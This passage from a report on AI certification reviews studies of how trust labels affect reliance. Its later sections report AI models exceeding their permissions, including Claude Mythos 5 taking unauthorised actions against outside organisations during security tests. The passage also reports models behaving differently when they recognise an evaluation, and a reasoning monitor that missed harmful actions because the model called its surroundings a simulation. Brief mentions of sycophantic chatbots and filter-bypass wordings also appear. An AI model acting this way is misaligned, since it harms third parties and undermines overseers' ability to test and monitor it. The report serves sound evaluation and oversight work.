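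In the first experiment, 128 people, most of them in Germany, imagined applying for a job through MyJob, a fictional AI system that decides which applicants get an interview. Those who saw a simple label rated their cognitive trust 0.95 points higher than those who did not, their affective trust 0.84 points higher, and their intention to use such a system 1.1 points higher.

The second experiment repeated this with 232 people and added a more detailed label. The simple label now raised cognitive trust by 2.06 points, more than twice as much as before, even though the scenario, label and recruitment method were the same. Both times, the researchers recruited participants through social media and direct messages. People recruited this way may be unusually willing to help a study succeed, and they are not typical of the public.

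The third experiment is therefore the most reliable of the three. It had the largest and most representative sample, with 846 participants, nearly all living in the United Kingdom, selected to resemble the British population in age, gender and ethnicity. Average cognitive trust was 5.06 with the detailed label and 4.27 without a label, a difference of 0.79. Intention to use was 0.64 points higher with the label. Both effects were smaller than in the other two experiments.

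In the third experiment, some participants rated high-stakes systems that screened job or university applications, and others rated systems that recommended music or television series. The label worked about equally well for both. In the Swiss survey, which seems to contradict this result, trust ratings also differed little once the spread of the answers was taken into account.

Affective trust rose by 0.94 points in the British sample, slightly more than cognitive trust did. This is worrying if trust should follow the evidence, because an audit can check how accurately a system screens job applications but cannot establish that the software cares about the applicants. Participants apparently took the label as a reason to think well of the system in general, including in ways a certificate could not support.

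### The effect on systems without a label

Each participant in the third experiment rated two systems. One group saw a label on only one of the systems, while the second group saw no labels. Cognitive trust in the system that neither group saw labelled averaged 3.92 in the first group and 4.21 in the second. Intention to use that system was also about 0.3 points lower in the first group, but the groups did not differ clearly in affective trust.

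A loss of 0.3 points on a seven-point scale is small, but it affects companies that have done nothing wrong. Whether customers are right to trust an uncertified system less depends on which companies apply for certificates and how hard the test is, as in the invented market of 1,000 AI systems. People who see only a label don't know which companies applied or how hard the test was.

The experiment probably exaggerates this effect, because participants read a statement that the unlabelled system had not received a certification label. Real products don't carry such notices, so a customer using an uncertified chatbot would have to remember that certificates exist and notice that one was missing. The statement may also have lowered the ratings given by people who read it, widening the gap between the labelled and unlabelled systems in the main comparison.

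### Who issues the certificate

Wischnewski and colleagues found that the effect of certification depended on trust in the issuer, so it matters whom people want as a certifier. When Scharowski and colleagues put this to their 302 participants as an open-ended question, about 49% named the government, 37% a non-governmental organisation and only 5% a company. Blösser and Weihrauch, in *A consumer perspective of AI certification*, ran an online experiment covering four areas in which AI makes decisions. They also found that consumers approved of non-profit certifiers more than for-profit ones, and of the government most of all. Approving of a certifier is not the same as trusting the systems it certifies, but it probably makes that trust more likely.

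Kahdan, Stead and Salge (2024), in *How to Certify AI*, came closer to measuring that link by running conjoint experiments with 203 people in Germany. In such an experiment, participants judge options that differ in several features at once, and researchers calculate how much each feature affects the judgement. The certifying organisation had the greatest influence on how trustworthy an AI application seemed. The criteria and frequency of certification mattered moderately, and self-certification hardly mattered.

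People therefore seem to pay more attention to who did the checking than to what they checked. This is sensible for someone who cannot evaluate the criteria, as long as the organisations they like are also the strict ones. Otherwise, people could trust an easy test by a respected public body more than a hard one by an unknown company.

Existing schemes do not match these preferences well. Companies issue most of the certificates described earlier, and the applicants usually pay for the audits. In January 2025, the non-profit foundation that owned the Digital Trust Label handed it to SGS, the testing company that had long been its auditing partner, according to SGS's *Starting the Next Chapter for the Digital Trust Label* (2025). Scharowski and colleagues tested the label before this transfer, so their results may not apply fully to the label under SGS. The criteria have also changed since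 the survey, and Swiss Digital Initiative's *2024 Digital Trust Criteria Catalogue* (2024) adds some written with generative AI in mind.

People who work with AI agree less about who should issue a label. In *Bridging the Communication Gap*, Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 practitioners, many of them software developers or engineers, about labels that show a model's performance and energy use, similar to the EU's energy labels. The issuer's credibility strongly affected their trust, but they disagreed about whether developers could certify themselves or needed a third party. Engineers can measure a model's speed or energy use fairly easily, which may explain why some of them would accept a developer's own figures, but a pharmacy customer can't check dosing advice in this way.

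A 2026 interview study, *Certified AI System = Trustworthy?*, compared 15 AI experts with 15 lay users. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a vendor's summary of the study, reports that the lay users saw certification more positively and treated it as a clear sign that they could trust a system. The experts wanted to know how rigorous the certification process was. Both groups preferred independent certifiers, and private companies came last.

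The two groups also disagreed about when to recheck a certified system. Lay users preferred a check every year, whereas experts wanted one whenever the system was updated. The experts have the better argument, because a system can change soon after an annual audit. The experts suggested preventing fake certificates with technical measures, such as cryptographic proof that a label is genuine, while the lay users wanted strict laws and penalties. For high-risk AI, both groups wanted certification to be mandatory and to include tests under real conditions. Experts added that a certifier of medical AI should test how well doctors perform with the system, not just the system itself.

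### What the label shows

A more detailed label can increase trust. In the second experiment by de Almeida and colleagues, the detailed label listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI from an expert group set up by the European Commission. It raised cognitive trust by about 0.55 points more than the simple label did. Participants learned which subjects the certifier had considered, which is useful, but not how well MyJob had done on any of them. A company could use the same method to make a weak certificate look thorough.

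Pfeuffer (2025), in *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products*, tested labels that can show poor ratings as well as good ones. In this experiment at the Catholic University of Eichstätt-Ingolstadt, 102 people rated imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants, first without labels and then with labels showing a low, intermediate or high level of data security and privacy. Some labels were graphical, like a traffic light, and others used text.

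Trust rose with the level shown on the label. Text labels produced more trust and less anxiety than graphical ones, but people were willing to pay a larger premium for better data protection when the label was graphical. A certifier that wants to reassure customers might choose a text label, while a company that wants to charge more might choose a graphical one. Customers need a label that is easy to understand correctly, which neither aim requires.

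Participants trusted unlabeled products about as much as those with an intermediate rating. They appear to have assumed that a product without a label was average. People who assume this trust a poor product more than it deserves, and a label that only good products carry does little to correct the mistake.

*The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2026) reports a follow-up study that used a traffic-light label for overall trustworthiness. The 100 participants, recruited in Germany and Austria, saw pictures of invented products with invented brands, some with an advertising slogan. Trust, acceptance and intention to use increased with the label's rating, and participants again treated unlabelled products much like those with an intermediate rating. The slogans had no effect on trust.

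Pfeuffer reports the strength of the evidence as a Bayes factor, which compares how likely the data would be if the label had an effect and if it had none. For trust, the factor has more than 230 digits. This leaves no real doubt that participants responded to the colours, but it does not mean that the effect was as large. Participants saw red, yellow and green labels within a few minutes of one another, so they could easily guess that green products were supposed to get better ratings.

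Participants who knew more about AI trusted highly rated products more than other participants did, and trusted low-rated products less. A graded label may therefore be least helpful to the people who know least about AI, who most need a simple mark. A poor rating had no effect on what participants thought of the brand, perhaps because they had never heard of the brands. A newspaper story about a red label on a famous company's chatbot could have a quite different effect.

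Both of Pfeuffer's experiments support using grades rather than marks that a product either has or lacks. A red label can lower trust, but customers are unsure what a missing mark means, as Scharowski and colleagues also point out. However, Pfeuffer assigned the ratings at random and deliberately gave participants no thresholds for them, so participants followed the grades without being able to judge whether they were right.

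Trust also depends on what the certificate covers. Participants in the study by Kahdan and colleagues found a high-risk AI application more trustworthy if the certificate was for the application itself than if it was for the development process or the company's management system. That preference makes sense for anyone who wants to know how a particular chatbot behaves. For low-risk applications, a management certificate was the most effective. Participants in the study by Wischnewski and colleagues most wanted seals showing that someone had verified the AI system, but they understood these seals least.

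### Why the results conflict

The table expresses each change in trust as a share of the full rating scale. For de Almeida and colleagues, it shows cognitive trust.

| Study | Label | Rise in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Scharowski and colleagues, high-stakes uses | Digital Trust Label | 9% |
| Scharowski and colleagues, everyday uses | Digital Trust Label | 7% |
| Wischnewski and colleagues | Trust seals | No general effect |
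| de Almeida and colleagues, first experiment | Simple | 16% |
| de Almeida and colleagues, second experiment | Simple | 34% |
| de Almeida and colleagues, second experiment | Detailed | 44% |
| de Almeida and colleagues, third experiment | Detailed | 13% |

The results may vary partly because of who issued the label. In the third experiment by de Almeida and colleagues, participants read that a foundation specialised in assessing AI had awarded the label after a panel of experts checked the system. Such a foundation is close to the kind of issuer people say they want. The Digital Trust Label also belonged to a foundation when Scharowski and colleagues tested it. If people respond to a label mainly when they trust its issuer, both teams tested labels under favourable conditions. This would fit the finding by Wischnewski and colleagues that seals affected only participants who trusted the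 issuer.

However, people who trust institutions may also be more trusting in general, so the issuer may not be the cause. To settle this, researchers would have to put the same seal on the same system and vary only the issuer's name.

Most participants had also probably never seen the Digital Trust Label before, so they were reacting to the researchers' explanation of it. Zahn (2022), in *WEF 2022*, reported that five Swiss companies had received the label by May 2022, a year before Scharowski and colleagues published their results. A customer who sees an unknown logo on a pharmacy's website gets no explanation unless they look for one. The interviewees expected the label to become more convincing if many companies used it, but one warned that too many labels would spoil the effect and complained that shoppers could hardly keep track of some 20 organic ones.

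Wischnewski and colleagues explain their result with a theory called the trust tipping point. As Fischer and colleagues describe it, labels affect trust more in systems that seem moderately trustworthy than in those at either extreme. For example, a label would do little to change the trust of someone who already relies on a route planner, or of someone who thinks a machine should never choose job applicants.

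The Swiss survey fits this theory only in part. Ratings of the high-stakes systems started near the middle of the scale and rose more than those of the everyday systems. But people were rather sceptical of AI in hiring at first, and their willingness to use it still rose by 28 points, from 36. That starting point could still count as moderate, and unless researchers decide in advance where the extremes begin, the theory can explain almost any result. If the theory is correct, a certificate would add little trust in a famous chatbot that people already have firm opinions about, and would add the most in an unfamiliar product from an unknown company.

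The invented scenarios probably made every label seem more important. A participant who has read three sentences about MyJob has little besides the label to judge it by. People who have used a real chatbot for a year remember its good and bad answers, have read about it in the news and know what their friends think of it, so a label would probably influence them less.

Random assignment does not remove demand effects either. In the British experiment, participants read that the label meant a system met established criteria for trustworthiness, and soon afterwards rated how much they trusted the system. A low rating would have meant doubting what the researchers had just told them. De Almeida and colleagues did not check in any of their experiments whether participants had noticed or understood the label. A useful control would be an official-looking badge with no assessment behind it. If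 it raised trust as much as the real label, people would be responding to the look of certification.

### What nobody has tested

None of these studies used a real certificate for a leading AI model. Researchers could show people Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, then ask whether they trust Claude more and what they think the certificate covers. If trust rose mainly among people who wrongly believed that an auditor had tested Claude's answers, the certificate would be misleading them, even if its wording were accurate.

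The studies also provide little evidence about how publishing more detailed results affects trust. Pfeuffer's traffic light resembles a grade, and the detailed label lists subjects without findings. No study compared a certificate alone with a certificate plus the failure rates, the unresolved faults or the applicant's earlier refusals. A Spanish-speaking customer might trust Dosewell less after reading that 11% of its answers to dangerous requests in Spanish were harmful, or more because the company seems honest for admitting it. The existing evidence does not favour either prediction.

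The most important missing comparison is between good and bad systems. MyJob did not exist, so participants could not be right or wrong to trust it more. To find out whether a certificate makes people's trust more accurate, researchers need working systems of different quality, including some that make mistakes.

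## Does a certificate change how people use a system, and what happens when the system errs?

Three experiments come closer to real use than the label studies do. Participants worked with an AI that was sometimes wrong, decided how much money to entrust to an AI, or chose between good and bad systems. Certificates had mixed effects, while accuracy figures for each system helped people choose better systems.

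### When following advice helps

Over-reliance and under-reliance are easiest to see when a person and an AI disagree. Suppose a pharmacy assistant answers 100 yes-or-no questions about whether two medicines are safe together. The assistant forms an opinion, then looks at the answer from Dosewell, the invented chatbot. The assistant's first opinion is right 60 times and Dosewell is right 80 times. Both are right on 48 questions, only Dosewell on 32, only the assistant on 12, and neither on 8.

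Keeping a wrong opinion when Dosewell is right is under-reliance. Giving up a right opinion when Dosewell is wrong is over-reliance. The assistant cannot tell these cases apart and follows Dosewell in half of each. Then Dosewell gets a certificate, and the assistant follows it in three quarters of each. The table also shows what would happen if Dosewell were right only 40 times. (Both would then be right on 24 questions, only Dosewell on 16, only the assistant on 36, and neither on 24.)

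| Dosewell's right answers | When they disagree, the assistant follows Dosewell | Errors from over-reliance | Errors from under-reliance | Assistant's final right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | Half the time | 6 | 16 | 70 |
| 80 | Three quarters of the time | 9 | 8 | 75 |
| 40 | Half the time | 18 | 8 | 50 |
| 40 | Three quarters of the time | 27 | 4 | 45 |

The certificate has the same effect on the assistant's behaviour in both cases, but it helps only if Dosewell is right more often than the assistant. An assistant who knew which of Dosewell's answers to accept would do far better, getting 92 answers right in the first case and 76 in the second. Information about where a system fails can therefore be much more useful than a general reason to trust it.

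### A certified system that makes mistakes

In an online study published in April 2026, Wischnewski, Scharmann, Ridder and Krämer tested certificates by having 644 people work with an AI system that identified bacterial infestation. The system was certified for some participants and not for others, and it was either reliable or unreliable. The results below come from OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect*, a vendor's summary of the paper.

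Before using the system, participants rated their trust at 3.53 on average if it was certified and 3.19 if it was not. They also planned to be less vigilant with a certified system (3.67 against 3.87). If the ratings ran from 1 to 5, as they do on a trust scale that Wischnewski helped develop, trust rose by 8% or 9% of the scale. That is close to the Swiss survey's result, although an earlier study by Wischnewski and colleagues found no general effect of seals.

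Once participants had used the system, its reliability was the strongest predictor of their trust and vigilance, and the certificate no longer had a direct effect on either. Experience can therefore correct misplaced trust in a certificate when people can see the system's mistakes. But a Dosewell customer who takes slightly too much of a medicine may feel fine and never learn that the answer was wrong, so trust based on the certificate could last much longer than it did in the experiment.

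The certificate still had an indirect effect through expectation violation, the gap between what people expected and what they got. An unreliable system disappointed people more if it was certified, and this disappointment lowered their trust. They did not necessarily end up trusting the certified system less than the uncertified one, because their trust in it started higher and could fall further before reaching the same level.

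A certificate on a weak product can therefore backfire on the company. Customers are right to lose trust sharply in an unreliable system, though they may do so only after the harm is done. They could also lose trust in other certified products, including good ones, but the study covered a single system, so it cannot show whether this happens.

The most surprising result is that, when the system was unreliable, participants who had the certified version were more likely to follow its correct advice. The measure, relative AI reliance, is usually how often people switch to the AI's answer when their own first answer is wrong and the AI's is right. OwnYourAI interprets the increase as evidence that certificates can guide people towards appropriate use of an imperfect system.

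That interpretation is too generous, because this measure covers only under-reliance. In the Dosewell example, the assistant's score on the measure rises from 50% to 75% after certification, even when the chatbot is so poor that the assistant's right answers fall from 50 to 45. Whether the certificate helped overall also depends on how often people accepted the system's wrong advice. If they accepted all its advice more readily, right or wrong, they were less careful.

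### Entrusting money to a robo-advisor

People often have to decide how much to rely on a system before they have seen it work. In *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) studied this decision by asking 520 people in Germany to imagine they had inherited €100,000. (The paper's abstract mistakenly gives the sum as €10,000.) They could invest any part of it through an adviser at an online bank. The rest would go into an account where inflation and fees would reduce its value.

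Each participant had one of four advisers. Three were versions of an AI called FinBot. The first came with no information about its quality. The second had a certificate from TÜV, a German testing organisation known for its car inspections. TÜV did not actually certify AI yet. The third had a mathematical proof that it worked correctly. The fourth adviser was a human, Holger Müller, whose qualifications met the standards of the German chamber of commerce.

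The proof should have been the strongest evidence. A tester can try only a limited number of cases, whereas this kind of proof, called formal verification, covers every possible input. It could establish, for example, that FinBot always recommends a low-risk portfolio to a customer who wants to avoid risk. (It could not establish that the portfolio would make money.)

| Adviser | Average trust, from 1 to 5 | Average investment | Median investment |
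|---|---|---|---|
| FinBot, no quality information | 3.16 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| FinBot, certified | 3.06 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| FinBot, mathematically verified | 3.04 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Human adviser | 3.27 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

Neither the certificate nor the proof clearly changed people's trust in FinBot, their mistrust of it or how dependable they thought it was. On average, people invested about €4,300 more with the proof than with no quality information, but individual investments varied so much that chance could easily explain the difference.

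Tausch and colleagues see a possible effect in the median of €65,000, and suggest that seals might influence behaviour without people noticing. The evidence for this is weak because many participants chose round sums such as €50,000 or €80,000, so the median could have moved by thousands of euros if a few people had chosen differently.

The information did affect how well people thought they understood FinBot. Their average self-rating rose from 2.95 out of 5 with no quality information to 3.16 with the certificate and 3.30 with the proof. Nobody tested their actual understanding. A short text about a proof may make people feel well informed without telling them much about how the system will behave.

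Half the participants then read that their investment with the adviser had gained 10% a year over five years, and the other half that it had lost 3% a year. Both groups also read that market conditions were partly responsible. Trust was 1.25 standard deviations higher after a gain than after a loss, which is a very large effect in psychology. Ratings of dependability averaged 4.91 out of 7 after a gain and 3.42 after a loss. By comparison, the differences between the three versions of FinBot explained less than 1% of the variation in trust.

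People thus reacted strongly to weak evidence and hardly at all to strong evidence. A single result is weak evidence because a good adviser can lose money in a bad market and a careless one can get lucky. Someone who judges FinBot by one result may trust it too much after a lucky gain or abandon it after an unlucky loss. A customer might similarly trust Dosewell too much after one good answer.

Tausch and colleagues had also expected trust to fall more after a failed investment if the adviser was certified or verified than if it was neither. They found no clear difference between the advisers. This does not necessarily conflict with the bacteria study, in which certified systems caused more disappointment. FinBot's certificate had not raised trust before the loss, so it probably had not raised participants' expectations either.

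Participants invested imaginary money and had nothing to gain or lose, which may be why they paid little attention to the adviser's quality. Those who trusted their adviser more invested more, but differences in trust explained only about a quarter of the variation in the sums, so trust ratings are a poor substitute for observing what people do.

Labels can change how much people use a system. *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) reports five studies in which 1,167 participants, who had a financial incentive to decide well, used an algorithm more when it was labelled as one that learns. That label described an ability of the algorithm rather than an outside check, so a certificate might have a different effect.

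### Choosing between good and bad systems

In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) had 330 participants each make 30 decisions about whether images showed skin cancer, whether to approve loans and whether hotel reviews were fake. Each time, participants could decide for themselves or delegate the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems of different quality. Each right answer earned them about 10 US cents.

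Good systems were right 90% of the time, compared with 15% for bad ones, which Erlei and colleagues call lemons after Akerlof's used cars. Based on earlier research, the researchers expected people to be right about 55% of the time on their own. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons. Participants did not know how many were lemons, and they got a new set of ten after each decision, so they could not find a good system and keep using it.

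Some participants saw only the systems' names, while others also saw an accuracy score for each. The scores were true but incomplete, because a third of the lemons scored about 90%, the same as every good system. Those lemons did well in tests but badly in use because of poor training data, much like a chatbot that passes a safety test in English and then fails in Spanish.

The scores did not clearly change how often people delegated, but they changed which systems people chose.

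| Lemons among the ten systems | Delegated decisions that went to a lemon, without scores | The same, with scores | Expected if people picked any high-scoring system | Extra right answers per ten decisions, with scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32.1% | 5.5% | 12.5% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 56.6% | 34.6% | 33.3% | 0.8 |
| 9 | 92.2% | 84.5% | 75.0% | 0.3, which could be chance |

Erlei and colleagues conclude that people became worse at using the scores as lemons became more common. Based on the fourth column, which is calculated from the paper's set-up, much of the decline may instead have happened because the scores became much less informative. People chose about as well as the scores allowed when there were six lemons, but with nine, three of the four high-scoring systems were lemons.

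Participants relied on AI too much when most systems were bad and too little when most were good. With nine lemons, they should have ignored the scores and decided for themselves, because even a high-scoring system would have been right only about a third of the time. Yet they delegated about a third of their decisions, whether or not they saw scores. With three lemons, they delegated only 60% of their decisions, although delegating would have been the better choice for most of them.

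Participants' estimates of the number of lemons hardly improved over the experiment, even though they learned after every decision whether the answer was right. Customers of real products get much less feedback and have to notice much rarer failures than those of a lemon that is wrong 85% of the time, so they probably need published figures even more.

Another 30 people faced nine lemons and one good system, but also saw a score for each system's data quality, which let them identify the good one every time. They got about three more right answers per ten decisions than people who saw only names. The good system was right 90% of the time, yet they delegated only 58% of their decisions. On average, they got about five fewer right answers out of 30 because they didn't delegate more. Erlei and colleagues suggest that overconfidence, a wish to stay in control or lingering distrust of AI might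 explain this.

The experiment simplifies certification in ways that favour disclosure. The scores were free, nobody could fake them, and companies could not train their systems to do well on the test. Accuracy is also easier to express as a number than safety or fairness.

### How to word a public result

A public result could state what the certification body tested, how often the system failed and what the certificate does not guarantee. The evidence best supports publishing the failure rate. Participants who saw accuracy scores avoided bad systems more often, even though the scores were incomplete. But they could compare ten systems on the same measure, and it is less clear that one figure for one chatbot would help.

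Readers also need to know what a failure rate is a percentage of. Dosewell gave harmful answers to 3% of *dangerous requests*. A customer who thought that 3% of all its answers were harmful would greatly overestimate the risk of getting a harmful answer to an ordinary question.

The case for stating a certificate's scope is mostly inference. If a certificate makes people expect too much, telling them exactly what it covers should make their expectations more realistic and reduce their disappointment when the system errs. OwnYourAI recommends explaining the scope and limitations for this reason. But the bacteria study compared certified systems with uncertified ones, so it didn't test whether a certificate's wording makes a difference.

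In the robo-advisor study, participants read that FinBot's certificate covered its standards and processes but "does not ensure that FinBot functions correctly". They trusted FinBot no more than a version without a certificate, possibly because of this disclaimer. If so, the disclaimer worked well, since a process certificate doesn't guarantee sound investments. To test this, Tausch and colleagues would have needed another group that saw the certificate without the disclaimer.

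*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a more direct test of warnings. People discussed a real personal dilemma with a sycophantic chatbot, which tended to agree with them too readily. A notice that it was an AI had no clear effect on their opinion of it. Notices about its sycophancy or the effects of such behaviour lowered trust by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations and made people slightly less likely to want to use it again. But the chatbot's advice influenced them almost as much as it did without these notices.

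The results suggest that specific warnings work better than general ones, but a warning may change people's opinions more than their behaviour. If Dosewell often gives harmful answers in Spanish, the pharmacy chain should do more than display a notice. It could send every Spanish-language question about doses to a pharmacist until it fixes the problem, which would also protect customers who never read the notice.

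A public result should also name the certifier and give the date of the tests. *Verified, not generated* (2026) studied AI-written course materials with an "expert-verified" label at a university. Students' accounts suggested that they trusted the label because they knew the person who had done the checking, and that they relied on it instead of checking the materials themselves. The paper warns that such a label can keep reassuring people after the checks have become superficial or an update has changed the AI's output. It recommends recording what someone checked, who did it and when, but the study did not test whether such a record makes readers more careful.

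Where the information appears probably matters too. Erlei and colleagues recommend putting it next to the AI's advice, not in a separate document, though they did not compare the two. For Dosewell, a short notice beside each answer about doses might read:

> Version 3.1 was certified in June 2026. When testers asked for dangerous doses, about 1 in 100 answers in English and 11 in 100 in Spanish were harmful. If you are using Spanish, check the dose with a pharmacist.

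Researchers could test this notice by showing it to some customers and a plain certification logo to others, then giving both groups right and wrong answers in each language. The notice would be better than the logo if Spanish speakers accepted fewer wrong answers and English speakers did not reject more right ones.

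## Do published results show that a system is safe?

The notice suggested for Dosewell, the invented pharmacy chatbot, would help customers only if the failure rates it listed matched those of the chatbot they were using. They might not, because some AI models can detect when they are being tested, and a company can change its product the day after a test. The assessor may also depend on the company for money or for access to the system. A published result can therefore be honest and still be a poor guide to a system's safety.

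### Models that recognise a test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests advanced AI models, often before release. Its tests include alignment evaluations, which check whether a model acts as intended and respects the limits people set. In one of these, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

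The figure shows that the model often suspected it was being tested, but not whether this changed its behaviour. Suppose a hypothetical AI agent exceeds its permissions in 1% of tasks when it suspects a test and in 20% when it does not. If it suspects a test in 96% of test cases, the testers will measure a rate of about 1.8%. If it suspects a test in only 10% of its real tasks, the rate in real use will be about 18%, ten times as high. But if suspicion made no difference to the agent's behaviour, the test would be accurate however often the agent recognised it.

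Readers of a published safety result need to know how much the model's awareness of being tested changed its behaviour, and in which direction. In the forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) argues that Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of this. Anthropic did look for test awareness in the model's internal activity as well as in its words. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, the internal evidence linked that awareness to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

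A model that suspects it is being tested may behave more carefully than it would in real use, which makes the result too favourable. The result can also be too unfavourable, because the model may behave worse if it assumes the people and systems in the test aren't real.

The problem is probably smaller for Dosewell, since a request for a dangerous dose looks much the same from a tester as from a customer. It is likely greater for agents that work for hours in an artificial environment, where many small details can reveal that they are being tested.

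### Failures that nobody tested for

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during security tests. It admitted that its pre-release audits had not warned it of such serious misalignment (behaviour that departs from what the developer intends). Anthropic had never tried a security exercise that could not be solved within the permitted scope and that also gave the model mixed clues about whether its surroundings were real.

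The hard part for Anthropic was thinking of the test, and the failure was easy to reproduce once it knew what to look for. In a simulated version of such an exercise, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic has since added the test to its pre-release checks but expects that other gaps remain.

More tests of the same kind would not have solved this problem. If a certification body sends Dosewell 2,000 dangerous requests and gets no harmful answers, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3 divided by 2,000, or 0.15%, by a standard statistical rule at 95% confidence. If customers sent 100,000 such requests a year, up to about 150 harmful answers would be consistent with that result. With 20,000 test requests and still no harmful answers, the limit would fall to 15. But the calculation assumes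 that the test requests resemble the real ones, and tests in English and Spanish don't show how Dosewell answers in Portuguese, however many are run.

Even after a failure comes to light, it may take time to understand. When Anthropic first disclosed three of the incidents in July, it described them as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe that everything they reached was part of a simulation. By September, the company had concluded that the models had explained away considerable evidence that this was false, and that it should not have relied so heavily on what they said they believed. It had also found the fourth incident, which it had missed in its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts.

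Anthropic deserves credit for correcting itself in public. But a certificate based on its July account would have relied on an explanation that the company corrected less than six weeks later. A scheme that publishes results needs a way to revise them and show readers what changed.

### Two readings of the same incident

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs of an AISI security test in July, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations outside the test. AISI (2026) judged that the actions did no real-world harm. The two organisations published separate analyses on 23 October.

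Anthropic and AISI both replayed the incident with other models. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's newer models began the attack between 0% and 13% of the time, compared with 83% for Mythos 5. Anthropic doubts that awareness of being tested explains the difference. AISI is unsure whether the newer models are better aligned or just more aware of being tested, because they talk about being evaluated far more often. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the same disagreement.

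Anthropic's view has some support. In its September assessment, the newer models also did better on a separate test of biased reasoning, the habit of reading evidence in whatever way allows a task to continue. Extra alignment training reduced that habit, which is a plausible cause of a real improvement. However, a model could have recognised that it was being tested here too.

AISI's caution seems the better starting point for a certification body, because wrongly passing a dangerous system harms people who had no say in the decision. The most useful experiment would keep the model the same and vary how much its surroundings look like a test. If the attack rate stayed low in the most realistic version, that would strongly support Anthropic's reading. If it rose, the original low rate would partly reflect the model's awareness that it was being tested.

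Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), who carried out AISI's analysis, also considered how to treat bad behaviour by a model that claims to be in a simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, they found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other developers, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5. They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure, whatever the model claims about simulations in its reasoning.

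Their advice suggests that failures deserve more weight than passes. A failed test shows that a model can misbehave, but a model may pass because it recognized the test. This is another reason for certification bodies to publish refusals to certify. They could also publish separate failure rates for cases in which the model mentioned a test and cases in which it did not. If the model mentioned a test in nearly every case, they should also tell readers that the second rate is based on very few cases.

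Nobody has to rely on tests alone, because developers can also monitor a system in use and block harmful actions as they happen. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the kinds of behaviour seen in its incidents. But another type of monitor, which reviews a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the worst case, because the model's talk of a simulation led the monitor to treat the actions as having no real consequences. AISI also warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Monitoring is still well worth having, but a certificate that relies on it should cover how well the monitors work.

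### An update that voids a result

A result covers one version of a system, with one set of permissions, on one date. Dosewell passed its June test with 60 harmful answers to 2,000 dangerous requests. Suppose the model had drafted 200 harmful answers and the filter had stopped 140 of them. In mid-September, customers complain that the filter blocks ordinary questions about painkillers, so an engineer relaxes it. It would now stop only 80 of the 200, and 120 harmful answers would reach customers, a rate of 6% when the standard allows 5%.

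The model has not changed, and the certificate is still in date. If nobody repeats the test before the certificate expires next June, customers will spend almost nine months using a chatbot that would fail it. A quarterly test, like the one AIUC-1 requires for AI agents, would find the problem by December. The quickest solution would be to repeat the test before the relaxed filter goes live.

In October, the pharmacy chain lets Dosewell order prescription drugs. The old test covered only what the chatbot tells people, so it doesn't address the greatest danger, which now comes from the chatbot's actions. Brinsa similarly compares an assistant that drafts emails for someone to review with an agent that can send them. Both may use the same model, but the agent can do damage before anyone notices. Brinsa therefore wants each approval to cover the permitted actions as well as the model.

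A result can also go out of date even if the company changes nothing. For example, someone may post a new wording that gets past Dosewell's filter. The table shows how a certification body could respond to each kind of change.

| What happens | What the June result still covers | A proportionate response |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer relaxes the filter. | The model's drafts, but not the answers customers see | Repeat the 2,000 requests before the change goes live. |
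| Dosewell gains permission to order drugs. | Its answers, but not its orders | Assess the orders separately before allowing any. |
| Someone publishes wording that defeats the filter. | Only the kinds of request in the original test | Try the new wording within days, and suspend the certificate if it works. |
| The chain updates a shop's opening hours. | Everything | None |

Brundage and colleagues want a certificate to lapse when the system changes materially. They propose that auditors periodically examine things that change slowly, such as how a company makes decisions about safety. Major events, such as a new release or a serious incident, would trigger a review, and automated monitoring would cover whatever can change overnight, including the settings around a model.

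The main obstacle is cost. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with what they call very high uncertainty, that an audit at the lowest of their four levels of assurance would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and take a few weeks to a few months. The next level might cost $1 million or more, and continuous access might cost several million dollars a year. A developer that released ten models a year would pay $3 million to $6 million a year to have them all audited at the lowest level. The leading developers could afford that, but a start-up probably could not. Rerunning an automated test after each change would cost far less than a new audit, though the certification body would have to keep changing the questions so that nobody could tune the system to them.

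Automatic expiry could also discourage repairs. If the pharmacy chain fixed the chatbot's failures in Spanish, the chatbot would no longer match its certificate, so the chain might prefer to leave them alone. A certification body could avoid this by letting a company make safety repairs at once and marking the certificate as under review until a retest.

Someone must also decide which changes are important. A company that wants to keep its certificate has a reason to call every change minor, and engineers may not notice that a small change matters. The certificate should therefore list in advance which changes trigger a review. A certification body can also catch unreported changes by testing the public version of a chatbot.

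### Assessors who depend on the company

Most companies choose and pay their own auditors. An auditor that fails a client may lose the next contract, and one with a reputation for strictness may get fewer clients. An auditor could be too lenient without falsifying anything, by choosing easier questions, testing fewer languages or accepting a weak explanation for a fault.

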